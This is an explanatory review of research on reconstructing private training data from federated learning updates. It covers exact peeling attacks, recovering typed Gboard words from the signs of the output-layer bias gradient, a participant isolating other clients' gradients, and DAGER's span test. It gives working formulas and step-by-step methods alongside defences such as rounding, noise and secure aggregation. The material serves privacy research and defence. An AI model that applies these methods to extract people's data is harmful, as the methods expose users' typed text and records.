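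Knowing the surface still greatly narrows the search. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but if the server knows the surface for a batch of 16, it only has to find 15 numbers per image. Bouros and Liavas attacked a three-layer fully connected network using this constraint, either strictly or as a penalty. They scored the results with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. For batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, Geiping and colleagues' attack averaged 0.482 and the best constrained version averaged 0.206. With batches of 256, every method scored between 0.577 and 0.597, so the constraint no longer helped.

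A large batch can contain more unknown numbers than the gradient has entries, and *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that different batches can then produce the same gradient. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-18's gradient has about 11.7 million entries, one per parameter, so a batch reaches this limit at 78 photos. Attacks that search for images matching the gradient fail far below this limit. In the paper's tests on ResNet-18, they worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30.

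### Peeling off one record at a time

Many networks follow a fully connected layer with the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's value for a record is negative, a small change to the neuron's weights doesn't affect the output, so the record contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If a neuron's value is positive for only one record in the batch (the neuron "fires" only for that record), its gradient comes from that record alone, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record exactly.

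Earlier attacks of this kind stopped when they ran out of such neurons. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends these attacks past that point with a technique from erasure codes, which rebuild messages when some packets get lost. The sender makes each packet by combining a random selection of the message's pieces. The receiver finds a packet that contains only one piece, reads it and removes that piece from all the other packets. This leaves some of them with only one piece, so the receiver can repeat the process.

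In the attack, neurons correspond to packets and records correspond to pieces. Suppose a batch contains records A, B and C, and one neuron fires only for A, a second for A and B, and a third for all three.

1. The server divides at the first neuron and gets A.
2. It runs A through its own copy of the model to compute A's share of every neuron's gradient, and subtracts it.
3. The second neuron's gradient now comes from B alone, so division gives B.
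4. After the server subtracts B, the third neuron gives C.

The server needs A's label to compute A's share, so it tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. A mixture of records does not reproduce that gradient under any label, so the server can use the same check to reject false candidates, which would spoil every later step if subtracted. The server can also confirm each recovery this way without seeing the original data.

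Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table shows the average share of the batch that a passive server recovered.

| Dataset | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
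| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone sensor readings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The abstract's figure of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 is correct for ImageNet but not for most of the other datasets. The result is still a large advance over SPEAR++, the best earlier passive method, which recovered batches of at most about 65 on a network of the same width.

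The attack recovers unusual records first. Some neurons fire for nearly every image, while others fire only for images far from the average, such as very dark ones. These rarely firing neurons supply the first unmixed gradients. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes, then stalled with 61 recovered in total. A large batch therefore protects typical records much better than unusual ones.

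The network in these experiments is also unusually vulnerable. Its first layer has 1,000 weights for every pixel, so the attacker has 1,000 gradient values per pixel position from which to recover only 128 unknown pixel values. Few people would choose a two-layer network like this for photos. The attack needs a fully connected first layer with ReLU, a classification task trained with cross-entropy loss, and the exact gradient from one FedSGD step. The passive tests also used random initial weights, as at the start of training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work.

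### Confirming records that nobody can recognise

Anyone can tell a recovered face from noise, but a false row of ages and incomes may look real. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on tabular data that lets the attacker confirm the results are correct. It requires an active server because it works by setting the model's parameters.

The server gives every first-layer neuron the same weights but a different bias. The weights turn each record into a score, and the bias sets the threshold above which the neuron fires. If the thresholds are 10, 20 and 30 and three records score 14, 23 and 27, the first neuron fires for all three, the second for the last two and the third for none. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's, after rescaling, leaves only the record that scored 14. The records at 23 and 27 are still mixed, so the server puts a new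 threshold between them in the next round.

To check whether a slice between two thresholds contains only one record, the server measures the slice again after changing the weights in later layers. One record gives a multiple of itself both times, so the proportions between its entries stay the same. Two records give a mixture, and their shares of it change between measurements, so the proportions change too.

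Diana and colleagues attacked a client with 2,048 records from a census income dataset. They recovered all of them in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth, with no false records. Their earlier attack took 20 rounds even with its best setting. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not have told the two apart.

The client has to train a fully connected ReLU network, send a FedSGD gradient over all its data in every round, and accept whatever parameters it receives. A hospital in a small federation could meet these conditions, but a phone that takes part once hardly could. The attacker needs no similar data, only the range of values each column can take. A passive server can't use this method, but the peeling attack also confirms its results and works on tabular data, as the HARUS row shows.

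### What the server has to know

Du and colleagues rank the kinds of help that attackers have assumed, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is information any server has, such as the model, the gradient and the number of records. General facts, such as the smoothness of photos, come next. Then come data similar to the client's, the client's training settings, and its batch-normalisation statistics. They consider these three strong assumptions because clients don't have to disclose them. The strongest is the ability to tamper with the model.

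This ranking fits a server run by a stranger better than one run by the system's operator. The organisation that runs the server often writes the client software too, in which case it chooses the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local passes, and decides which statistics clients upload.

**Labels and normalisation.** Huang, Gupta and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that Geiping and colleagues' attack implicitly assumed that the attacker knew both the labels and the batch-normalisation statistics. Without this information, the attack was much weaker.

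Labels are the easier of the two to replace. The server can usually infer them from the gradient if no two records in the batch share a label, according to Valadi and colleagues. Knowing the labels helps some attacks more than others. Bouros and Liavas tried to recover the input vectors to the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image network, from batches of 256. One of their methods reached a cosine similarity to the true vectors of 0.957 with known labels and 0.614 without them. An older attack that ignores labels scored 0.919.

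Batch normalisation layers rescale values inside the network. In training mode, they use the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's gradient depends on the other images. In inference mode, they use fixed running averages from earlier training, which makes the attacker's search for the images much easier. If a client trains in training mode but uploads its running averages, the server can calculate the batch's mean and variance. Suppose the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch mean. If the average moved from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch mean was (2.1 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 3. If the client doesn't upload these averages, or the network has no such layer, the attacker can't recover the statistics this way.

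Clients normally report the number of records along with their new weights, as *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes. Without a report, the server can often infer the size of a batch from the number of independent rows in a fully connected layer's gradient. Guessing too high does the attack little harm. For batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, one of Bouros and Liavas's attacks scored 0.161 with the correct number, 0.236 when it assumed 12, and 0.034 when it assumed 32 (lower is better). The extra slots gave it more chances to find every image. However, the score counts only the best 16 results, which a real attacker would have to pick out.

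**Learning rate and local steps.** Under FedAvg, the server has to divide the total change in the weights by the learning rate to get an approximate gradient. With one local step, the result is the true gradient. With more steps, it also includes gradients computed at intermediate weights that the server never receives.

Du and colleagues measured the effect of extra local steps on four CIFAR-10 images. The LPIPS score rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight, and they treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Knowing the client's batch size and other settings barely helped the attacker. With ten mini-batches, the score was 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it. The extra steps themselves degraded the reconstructions, so even an operator who knows every setting gains little from this attack. But Du and colleagues tested only up to ten steps, using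 attacks designed for single gradients, and Valadi and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered data from updates covering several local epochs.

**Similar images.** Some attackers first train a generative model on pictures like the client's. They then search over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels, so every guess looks like a plausible photo. In Du and colleagues' tests, this helped with larger images but failed on images unlike the generator's training data, such as cartoon-style guitars when it had learned from photos. The attack also lost the details that would matter most, such as the time on a clock or the text in a picture, though it recovered the clock's outline and the picture's background.

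Valadi and colleagues tested how much any such hint could help by starting the search from the true image with noise added. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, three modern image networks, the search recovered recognisable content only if at least about 40% of the pixels were already right. Sometimes the result looked less like the true image than the starting point did.

Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks throughout 100 rounds of training and succeeded only in the early rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, the attack stopped working after about 15 rounds. A passive server can still keep the updates from the first rounds and analyse those. Some networks are also vulnerable later in training. Bouros and Liavas successfully attacked fully connected networks that had already trained for 20 epochs.

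### Encryption, rounding and noise

Encryption in transit doesn't affect any of these attacks, but secure aggregation does, because it hides the single client's update that they start from.

Clients can also change their updates before sending them. Du and colleagues tested this with 100 clients and found that rounding each entry of the gradient to two bits stopped the strongest attacks. With a ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-100, the rounding reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Most of the other methods they tried, including added noise, also worked by their standard, which allowed an accuracy loss of up to 30%.

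Clipping alone did almost nothing to prevent reconstruction. This is unsurprising if clipping scales the whole update by one factor, because cosine similarity does not depend on scale, and the factor cancels when the server divides a row of the weight gradient by the corresponding bias gradient.

The peeling attack relies on exact division and subtraction, and the experiments used 64-bit gradients. Coarse rounding or noise should disrupt it badly, because an error in the first recovered record carries over into all the others.

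### The dispute over real systems

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 the country's privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that one participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues use this case to argue that exaggerated fears can stop useful work.

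Their own experiments gave a passive server favorable conditions. It attacked a single photo whose label it had, and the network did not use dropout (randomly switching neurons off during training). For the main comparison, they picked the most vulnerable of five photos and ran 30 attacks on each network.

| Network | How the client trained | Recognisable image? |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | One ImageNet photo | Partly |
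| Swin-T | Two ImageNet photos | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | One ImageNet photo | No |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to small images | CIFAR-10 images | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation before convolution | Training mode | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after convolution | Training mode | No |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after convolution | Inference mode | Yes |
| YOLOv8-nano (object detection) | One image | No |
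| YOLOv8-nano, heavily simplified | One image, inference mode | Yes |

They conclude that high-fidelity reconstruction by a passive server isn't a critical risk for modern image systems. Four of the six authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but independent groups have reached similar conclusions. Du and colleagues call the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) found that none of the leading attacks it tested worked in a realistic setting. *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, by Wang, Hugh and Li, found only a limited threat to production systems.

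Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, presented at the same conference as Du and colleagues' study. They blame earlier failures on the search method. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only part of the gradient and adds a regularisation step. They report high-fidelity reconstruction under test conditions drawn from a review of research and industry practice.

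The exact attacks depend on a network that begins with a fully connected layer over the whole image, and none of the networks in the table above begins with one. The exact attacks are therefore consistent with Valadi and colleagues' results. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi are right that people have underestimated leakage from networks that do begin this way, and such networks are common for tabular data. A model that predicts hospital readmissions probably learns from tables of patient data, so Valadi and colleagues' results on photos are weak evidence about the Swedish case.

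Their disagreement with Fan and colleagues is harder to explain, since both groups say they tested realistic conditions. Valadi and colleagues treat repeated failure to reconstruct an image as proof that the gradient doesn't contain it, but the failures don't prove this. With the label known and dropout off, the true image would reproduce the gradient of a network like ViT-B/16 exactly. If the search ends on an image that matches less well, the gradient still distinguishes the two images, and the search has failed to find the true one.

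Du and colleagues' own data include an example of such a failure. Their attack on the image network GoogleNet improved its score from 0.205 when it matched the whole gradient to 0.088 when it matched only one early block with 2.27% of the parameters. The whole gradient already contained the information, but matching less of it made the information easier to find. This supports Fan and colleagues' explanation. Valadi and colleagues matched gradients with Geiping and colleagues' objective and did not try FedLeak, so their failures can't rule out that explanation.

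Du and colleagues judge attacks largely by average similarity, which can hide a breach because one recognisable photo in a batch is enough. Diana and colleagues likewise argue that an attack recovering only 10% of records is a breach if the attacker can tell which ones are right. A failed reconstruction can also score higher than a successful one. Valadi and colleagues' result for ConvNeXt-T scored 0.343 on SSIM, a scale where 1 means identical, but showed no recognisable object, while one of their successes on ResNet-18 scored only 0.054. They therefore relied partly on looking at the pictures, which is sensible but means that what counts as a leak depends on their judgement.

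When a client trains a modern image network for several local steps, a passive server using the standard search probably can't recover much. FedLeak is the main reason to doubt this. A client that sends a single exact gradient from a fully connected network is much less protected. In that case, the attacker needs only the model and the update, which every server in the basic scheme already has.

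## Recovering typed words from Google keyboard updates

Searching for data that reproduces a client's gradient works much worse on text than on photos. It is hard to improve a guess at text in small steps because words, unlike pixel brightness, have no values in between. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, ran Zhu and colleagues' search on the gradient from "how are you" and got "how are venue" after 1,000 steps. From the pair "how are you doing" and "where are you going", they got "how are sure cow" and "haha where are Tell van".

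Their own attack recovers the typed words from the signs of some of the gradient's entries, without a search. A passive server can run it, and so can anyone else who has both the model a client received and the model it sent back.

### The model inside the app

The attack targeted the model that suggests the next word in Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which had more than 5 billion downloads. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Gradient Information From Google GBoard NWP LSTM Is Sufficient to Reconstruct Words Typed* (2022), describes how they obtained the model. They gained full administrative access to a Google Pixel 2 phone and copied the model and its dictionary from the app's private folder. The copied model could make predictions but could not be trained, so they rebuilt it in software that allowed training and checked that both versions gave identical outputs.

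The researchers did the rest on their own computers. They trained the rebuilt model on collections of text messages and attacked the resulting updates, never intercepting an update from a real user. The experiments show what a server could read from such an update, but they are not evidence that anyone at Google did so.

The dictionary has 9,502 entries, including one that marks the start of a sentence and one that stands in for every unknown word. The model converts each typed word into 96 numbers and passes them to a recurrent layer of 670 units, which combines them with a running summary of the sentence so far. At position $t$ in the text, the result is a vector $h_t$, again of 96 numbers. An output layer turns this into one score per dictionary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

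$$z_t = W h_t + b, \qquad p_{t,k} = \frac{e^{z_{t,k}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{t,j}}}$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the next word is entry $k$. The bias $b$ has one number per dictionary entry, and the attack recovers the words from these 9,502 numbers alone.

### Why the sign gives a word away

Suppose the client typed word $c$ at position $t$. The loss there is $-\log p_{t,c}$, which is small if the model gave that word a high probability. Substituting the softmax formula gives

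$$L_t = -z_{t,c} + \log \sum_j e^{z_{t,j}}$$

Raising the score of word $k$ increases the second term at the rate $p_{t,k}$. If $k$ is the typed word, the first term also falls at a rate of 1. Each bias adds directly to its word's score, so the loss responds to the bias in the same way. Adding up all positions gives a formula equivalent to one that Suliman (2026), in *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*, derives:

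$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \sum_t p_{t,k} - m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of times the client typed word $k$. The gradient is the total probability the model gave the word, minus the number of times it appeared. If the client never typed the word, $m_k$ is zero and the gradient is positive, so a negative gradient proves that the client typed it.

For example, take a dictionary of four words and a client who types "see you soon".

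| | see | you | soon | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at position 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability at position 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability at position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Times typed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.9 |

The model thought "later" was the likeliest third word, but its gradient is still positive because the client didn't type it.

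Training moves each parameter against its gradient, so the biases of typed words usually rise and all the others fall. The server subtracts the old biases from the new ones and looks up the entries that rose. Suliman and Leith trained the Gboard model for one step, with a learning rate of 0.001, on the sentence "learning online is not so private". Six biases rose:

| Dictionary entry | Rise in bias | Word |
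|---|---|---|
| 7437 | 0.000995 | learning |
| 4904 | 0.000994 | online |
| 209 | 0.000998 | is |
| 1808 | 0.000994 | not |
| 26 | 0.000997 | so |
| 6314 | 0.000995 | private |

The paper's table shows these increases with a minus sign because it uses the sign of the gradient. Dividing an increase by the learning rate gives the size of the gradient. The gradient for "is" was −0.998, which means the model had given "is" a total probability of only 0.002 across the sentence.

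FedAvg doesn't obscure this signal much. The gradient for an untyped word is positive whatever the current weights are, so every local step lowers that word's bias. Without noise, extra steps can't make an untyped word look typed.

The attack can still miss words, especially common ones. If a client's messages contain 1,000 words and the model assigns "the" an average probability of 3% across them, those probabilities add up to 30. If the client typed "the" only 20 times, the gradient for "the" is 30 − 20 = +10, so the word looks untyped.

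### How many words the attack finds

The earlier paper counted the share of words recovered from a single gradient over several messages, with some help from a spell checker.

| Messages in the batch | Texts of four words | Texts of eight words | Tweets of ten or more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 16 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| 48 | 91.8% | 85.8% | 88.5% |

The table shows accuracy dropping by up to 12 percentage points as batch size grows, although Suliman and Leith describe it as unaffected. One would expect this drop if common words go missing as text accumulates. But even a batch of 48 messages gives very little protection.

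*Two Models are Better than One* extends the test to clients with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 sentences of four words each, about the average length in Gboard's training data. Suliman and Leith used both FedSGD and FedAvg, with up to 1,000 passes over the client's data. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of typed words the attack finds with the share of its reported words that are correct. The score stayed high and barely changed across all these conditions, including when the client split its sentences into batches of 32.

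The dictionary sets the upper limit on the score, because unusual names, slang and most passwords aren't among its 9,502 entries. When a client types one of these, the attacker learns only that the word was unknown. Suliman and Leith compare this to redaction and suggest that designers choose the dictionary with privacy in mind. They also expect a model that predicts characters instead of words to be much harder to attack. A larger dictionary redacts less, and Google's later models had larger ones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports dictionaries of 10,000 to 20,000 words for next-word prediction and about 30,000 for correcting text during typing.

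### Putting the words in order

A list of words can be sensitive, but a whole message is more so. In their earlier paper, Suliman and Leith tried every order of the recovered words and kept the one whose gradient best matched the client's. This recovered 79% of four-word text messages perfectly when the client's update came from a single message. But the number of orders to try rises from 24 for four words to more than 3.6 million for ten.

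The later method uses the client's updated model to complete sentences. Training on a message makes the model more likely to continue that message's opening words correctly.

1. Give the updated model the start-of-sentence marker and one recovered word.
2. Set the probability of every word outside the recovered list to zero, and choose the most likely of the rest.
3. Add that word to the sentence and repeat until the sentence is complete.
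4. Start again with another recovered word.

This produces one sentence for every recovered word, and the client never typed many of them. To pick out the real ones, the attacker compares the original model with the updated one. The log-perplexity of a sentence is the sum of $-\log p$ over its words, so it is high when the model gives the sentence a low probability. With $PP_0$ for the original model and $PP_1$ for the updated one, each sentence gets the score

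$$\frac{PP_0 - PP_1}{PP_0}$$

Suppose the perplexity of "meet me at noon" falls from 20 to 5, which gives a score of 0.75, while that of "how are you doing" falls from 8 to 7, which gives 0.125. The second sentence has a fairly low perplexity after training, but its perplexity was already low before because the sentence is common. The larger fall is better evidence that the client typed "meet me at noon". The attacker keeps as many top-scoring sentences as the client had, a number clients normally report to the server.

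The reconstructed sentences became more accurate as local training increased from 50 to 100 to 1,000 passes, because the model fitted the client's messages more closely. Training with this many passes is much less realistic than the setting needed to recover words, because the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published for Gboard makes one pass over a phone's data per round.

Suliman and Leith partly address this. Under FedSGD, the attacker can magnify the difference between the two models. Adding 99 more copies of the difference has the same effect as raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and the updated model then completes the client's sentences more readily. They report that this sometimes gives high-quality reconstructions after a single step. However, the method builds only one sentence from each starting word, so if a client sent ten different messages that begin with "I", the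 attacker can get at most one of them exactly right. The evidence that a server could read a phone's vocabulary is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could read whole messages.

### Adding noise on the phone

Clipping doesn't hide the words, because scaling down a whole update doesn't change the sign of any value in it. Central noise doesn't help either, because the server adds it after receiving the update. Suliman and Leith therefore tested noise that the client adds itself.

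When the client added noise to the gradient at every training step, the attacker could still recover typed words by ignoring small changes in the words' biases. With this filter, recovery was almost as good at a standard deviation of 0.1 as with no noise. Without it, even a standard deviation of 0.001 produced many false positives, because the noise raised the biases of many untyped words. After 1,000 passes over 256 sentences, the unfiltered attack reported about 600 words, and only about 300 were real. The filter worked because the real words' biases had moved further than those of the false ones.

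The final parameters contain less noise than this because the client multiplies each noise draw by the learning rate of 0.001, and independent draws partly cancel. Over 1,000 passes through eight batches, the draws add up to a standard deviation of about 0.009.

Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, worked better as a defence. Under FedAvg, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 sharply reduced recovery, even with the filter. Under FedSGD, the attack recovered words reliably only up to 0.0001. The example sentence suggests a reason for this difference. One step raised each typed word's bias by about 0.001, a rise that is still detectable with noise of 0.0001 but not with noise of 0.01. The many local steps in FedAvg produce a larger rise, which is harder to hide.

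According to Suliman and Leith, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 ruins the reconstructed sentences but also makes the model useless. They give no accuracy figures, and they looked at one client's noisy model, not an average over many clients. If 6,500 phones each added noise of 0.01, averaging would shrink it about 80-fold, to roughly 0.0001. They didn't test whether the shared model could still learn with that much noise in every round. Their conclusion that local noise is ineffective holds for small amounts, but they haven't shown that enough noise to hide a phone's words would ruin the shared model.

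### Secure aggregation run by the same company

Secure aggregation would hide the individual update that the attack starts from. Suliman and Leith object that users would still have to trust Google, which runs both the server and the system that certifies the phones' public keys. If Google runs that system dishonestly, the server can group a phone with fake clients and isolate its update. They argue that a user who already trusts Google not to do this gains little from federated learning.

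Suliman, Leith and Halimi, in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, compare federated learning with sending the raw text to a central server that keeps it in memory and deletes it after training. They consider the two identical for privacy because both need an honest operator.

This objection is overstated. An update leaves out words that aren't in the dictionary, and sentences are hard to rebuild from it after one training pass. More importantly, secure aggregation stops an employee or intruder from reading individual updates if they can read the server's memory but can't change its software or keys. The same person could read raw text immediately. The objection is much stronger when the attacker controls the whole system.

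Suliman and colleagues also ran the word attack on combined updates. Adding more clients to the sum did little to reduce the share of words recovered when the output layer had a bias, but without the bias the attack became less effective as the number of clients grew. Removing that one set of parameters could therefore weaken the attack considerably. But the server learns only that somebody in the round typed a word. With thousands of phones in a round, the list would probably include much of the dictionary, which reveals little about any one person.

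The researchers found other ways in which Google could connect training to individuals. They decrypted traffic from a Pixel 4a and saw Gboard log its federated training activity in messages that carried the phone's Android ID, which Google can link to the user's account. A separate configuration service assigns phones to training groups, and its requests also identify the device, so Google could in principle choose a group for a particular phone. The app also answers an eligibility check before training and sends the answer to the server without aggregation. None of this shows that Google misused these channels.

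In a June 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues at Google describe stricter handling inside the training service, which discards network addresses and other connection data before aggregation. They say the token the service uses to check a phone's integrity contains no device identifier. The two accounts partly concern different systems, and the training service can discard an identifier that Google's general logging system still receives.

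### What Google had added by 2023

In 2022 Suliman and Leith knew of no real deployment of secure aggregation. By June 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues, Google had used it in production for a small model that decides when to correct individual key presses. That month Google launched a US English next-word model with both secure aggregation and differential privacy. Xu and colleagues list a Spanish model for Spain that also uses both.

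Google could not state a formal privacy guarantee for the model in its planted-phrase test because it couldn't verify that phones joined at random. The newer training method, DP-FTRL, doesn't require random sampling. Its guarantee depends on how many rounds a phone joins and how far apart they are, which a timer on the phone controls. For most models, a phone had to wait two to six days before it could join again. Each round combined at least 6,500 clipped updates, and the server added noise scaled to seven times the most one phone could contribute.

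Xu and colleagues give the privacy budgets as $\rho$, the measure used in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy. As with $\varepsilon$, a smaller value means a stronger guarantee.

| Next-word model | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | $\rho$ | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | No |
| English (US), without secure aggregation | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | No |
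| Spanish (Spain), with secure aggregation | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | No |
| Spanish (Spain), without secure aggregation | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | No |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |

The stronger privacy guarantees didn't come from secure aggregation. The Spanish model that used it had a weaker guarantee than the one that didn't, and the US English model's guarantee improved largely because each phone took part less often. The model for Portugal had the weakest guarantee because its population of about 830,000 phones was so small that the same phones had to take part often.

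With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the values from 0.25 to 1.86 correspond to $\varepsilon$ between 4.49 and 13.69. At $\varepsilon = 4.49$, one phone's participation could in the worst case raise the chance of some result from 1% to about 89%. At $\varepsilon = 13.69$, it could raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 88%. The actual leakage may be far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't rule these cases out.

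The guarantee covers the models that come out of training, including the intermediate ones, but not the individual updates. For models without secure aggregation, only Google's internal controls prevented an insider from running Suliman and Leith's attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, a separate team runs the training service, the service doesn't log individual updates or give anyone access to them, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. They also state, as Google's critics do, that the protection from secure aggregation assumes that the server follows the protocol and that the key exchange is correct.

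Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models with differential privacy by February 2024. Google had reduced $\varepsilon$ to 0.994 for Portuguese in Brazil and for Spanish in several Latin American countries. Of the next-word models, they list only those for US English and for Spanish in Spain as using secure aggregation.

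## A participant recovering other participants' text

A client doesn't need access to the server to study other clients' data, because it receives the combined model after each round. Suppose several law firms jointly fine-tune a language model on their own documents. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how one participant could recover exact sentences from the others' text. Earlier attacks by participants produced look-alike images or general facts about the data.

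### Isolating the other clients' gradient

Suppose $c$ clients take part in a round. Client $j$ computes one gradient $g_j$ at the current parameters $w_t$, and the server averages the gradients and takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, G, \qquad G = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} g_j$$

The attacker receives both $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$. If it knows the learning rate $\eta$, it can rearrange the first equation to get $G$. Multiplying $G$ by $c$ turns the average back into a sum, and the attacker subtracts its own gradient from that. Dividing by the number of other clients gives their average:

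$$G = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R = \frac{c\,G - g_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

For example, suppose four clients train a model with a learning rate of 0.1. If one parameter moves from 2.00 to 1.95, its average gradient was 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, and the four gradients add up to 2.0. An attacker whose own gradient was 0.8 can subtract it to find that the other three add up to 1.2 and average 0.4. The attacker can do the same for every parameter.

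The client in this attack never breaks the protocol, although the paper's title refers to stealing and its abstract to a malicious client. It trains normally, sends a correct update and does the subtraction later on its own computer, so the server has nothing to detect. This makes it a passive attacker, or a "semi-honest" client in the terms of *Simple Yet Effective* (2025).

### Earlier attacks by participants

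Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, described an attacker who imitates a class of images that only the victim has. Suppose the victim trains on handwritten 3s and 1s, and the attacker has only 1s. The shared model learns to recognise 3s from the victim's updates, which gives the attacker a way to test its own drawings:

1. Train a second network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into images that the shared model classifies as 3s.
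2. Label these fake 3s as some other class, train on them and upload the update.
3. Wait for the victim to train again. To separate real 3s from the fakes, the shared model has to learn finer details of what a 3 looks like.
4. Use the new model to improve the generator, and repeat.

On photos of faces, the generator produced a close likeness of one person. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this because the attacker uses only the shared model. Noise that hides any single photo doesn't prevent it either, because the generator learns what the whole class looks like. Hitaj and colleagues argued that federated learning could therefore be more dangerous than collecting everyone's data centrally. With central collection, only the service provider can violate users' privacy, but in federated learning any user can attack any other.

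In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) objected that the fakes resemble the training data only when all members of a class look alike, as with digits or photos of one person. Against a gender classifier, the same method produced a generic female face, which doesn't reveal whose photos the model trained on. They also knew of no real deployment in which one participant holds all the data for a class.

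Their own attack uses property inference and begins with the subtraction described above. For example, to learn whether the people in another participant's photos wear glasses, the attacker uses its own photos of people with and without glasses and computes the gradients they would produce on the current model. It trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of gradient, then applies the classifier to the other participant's gradient. With two participants training a gender classifier, the attack detected batches of people in sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0 and eyeglasses with 0.94, although glasses have little to do with gender. It could also detect the rounds in which a particular person's photos entered and left the training data.

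In a more active version, the attacker also trains their copy of the model to recognise the property as a second task. The resulting updates push the shared model to separate records with the property from those without it, which makes their gradients easier to tell apart. The attacker still sends well-formed messages, so Melis and colleagues count this version as honest-but-curious too.

On images, the attack became less accurate once more than about a dozen participants took part, but on text it worked better with larger groups. When used to identify who wrote Yelp reviews, it still did well for many of the reviewers with 30 participants. One reason is that a text model's gradient reveals which words a batch contains. In 2018, a participant could therefore learn which words the others' text contained, and words such as "knee" and "shoulder" indicate a review of an orthopaedist. However,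 a list of words doesn't show which sentences they came from.

### Testing words against a gradient

*DAGER* (2024) describes how a server can recover whole sentences from one client's gradient. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The length $d$ of this list, called the model's hidden dimension, is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMa-2 7B.

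Attention layers, which let the model relate tokens to one another, begin by multiplying the embeddings by a weight matrix $W$. If $Z$ holds the embeddings of all the tokens in a batch, one per row, and $Q = ZW$ is the result, then the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

As in Deng and colleagues' membership test, this gradient consists of weighted sums of the layer's inputs, here the batch's embeddings. The set of all such sums is called the span of the embeddings, and the server can normally work it out from the gradient's columns. Deng and colleagues use the span to check a known text, but DAGER doesn't need one. It measures how far the embedding of each token in the model's vocabulary lies from the span. Tokens from the batch are at distance zero, apart from rounding errors, and other tokens almost never are.

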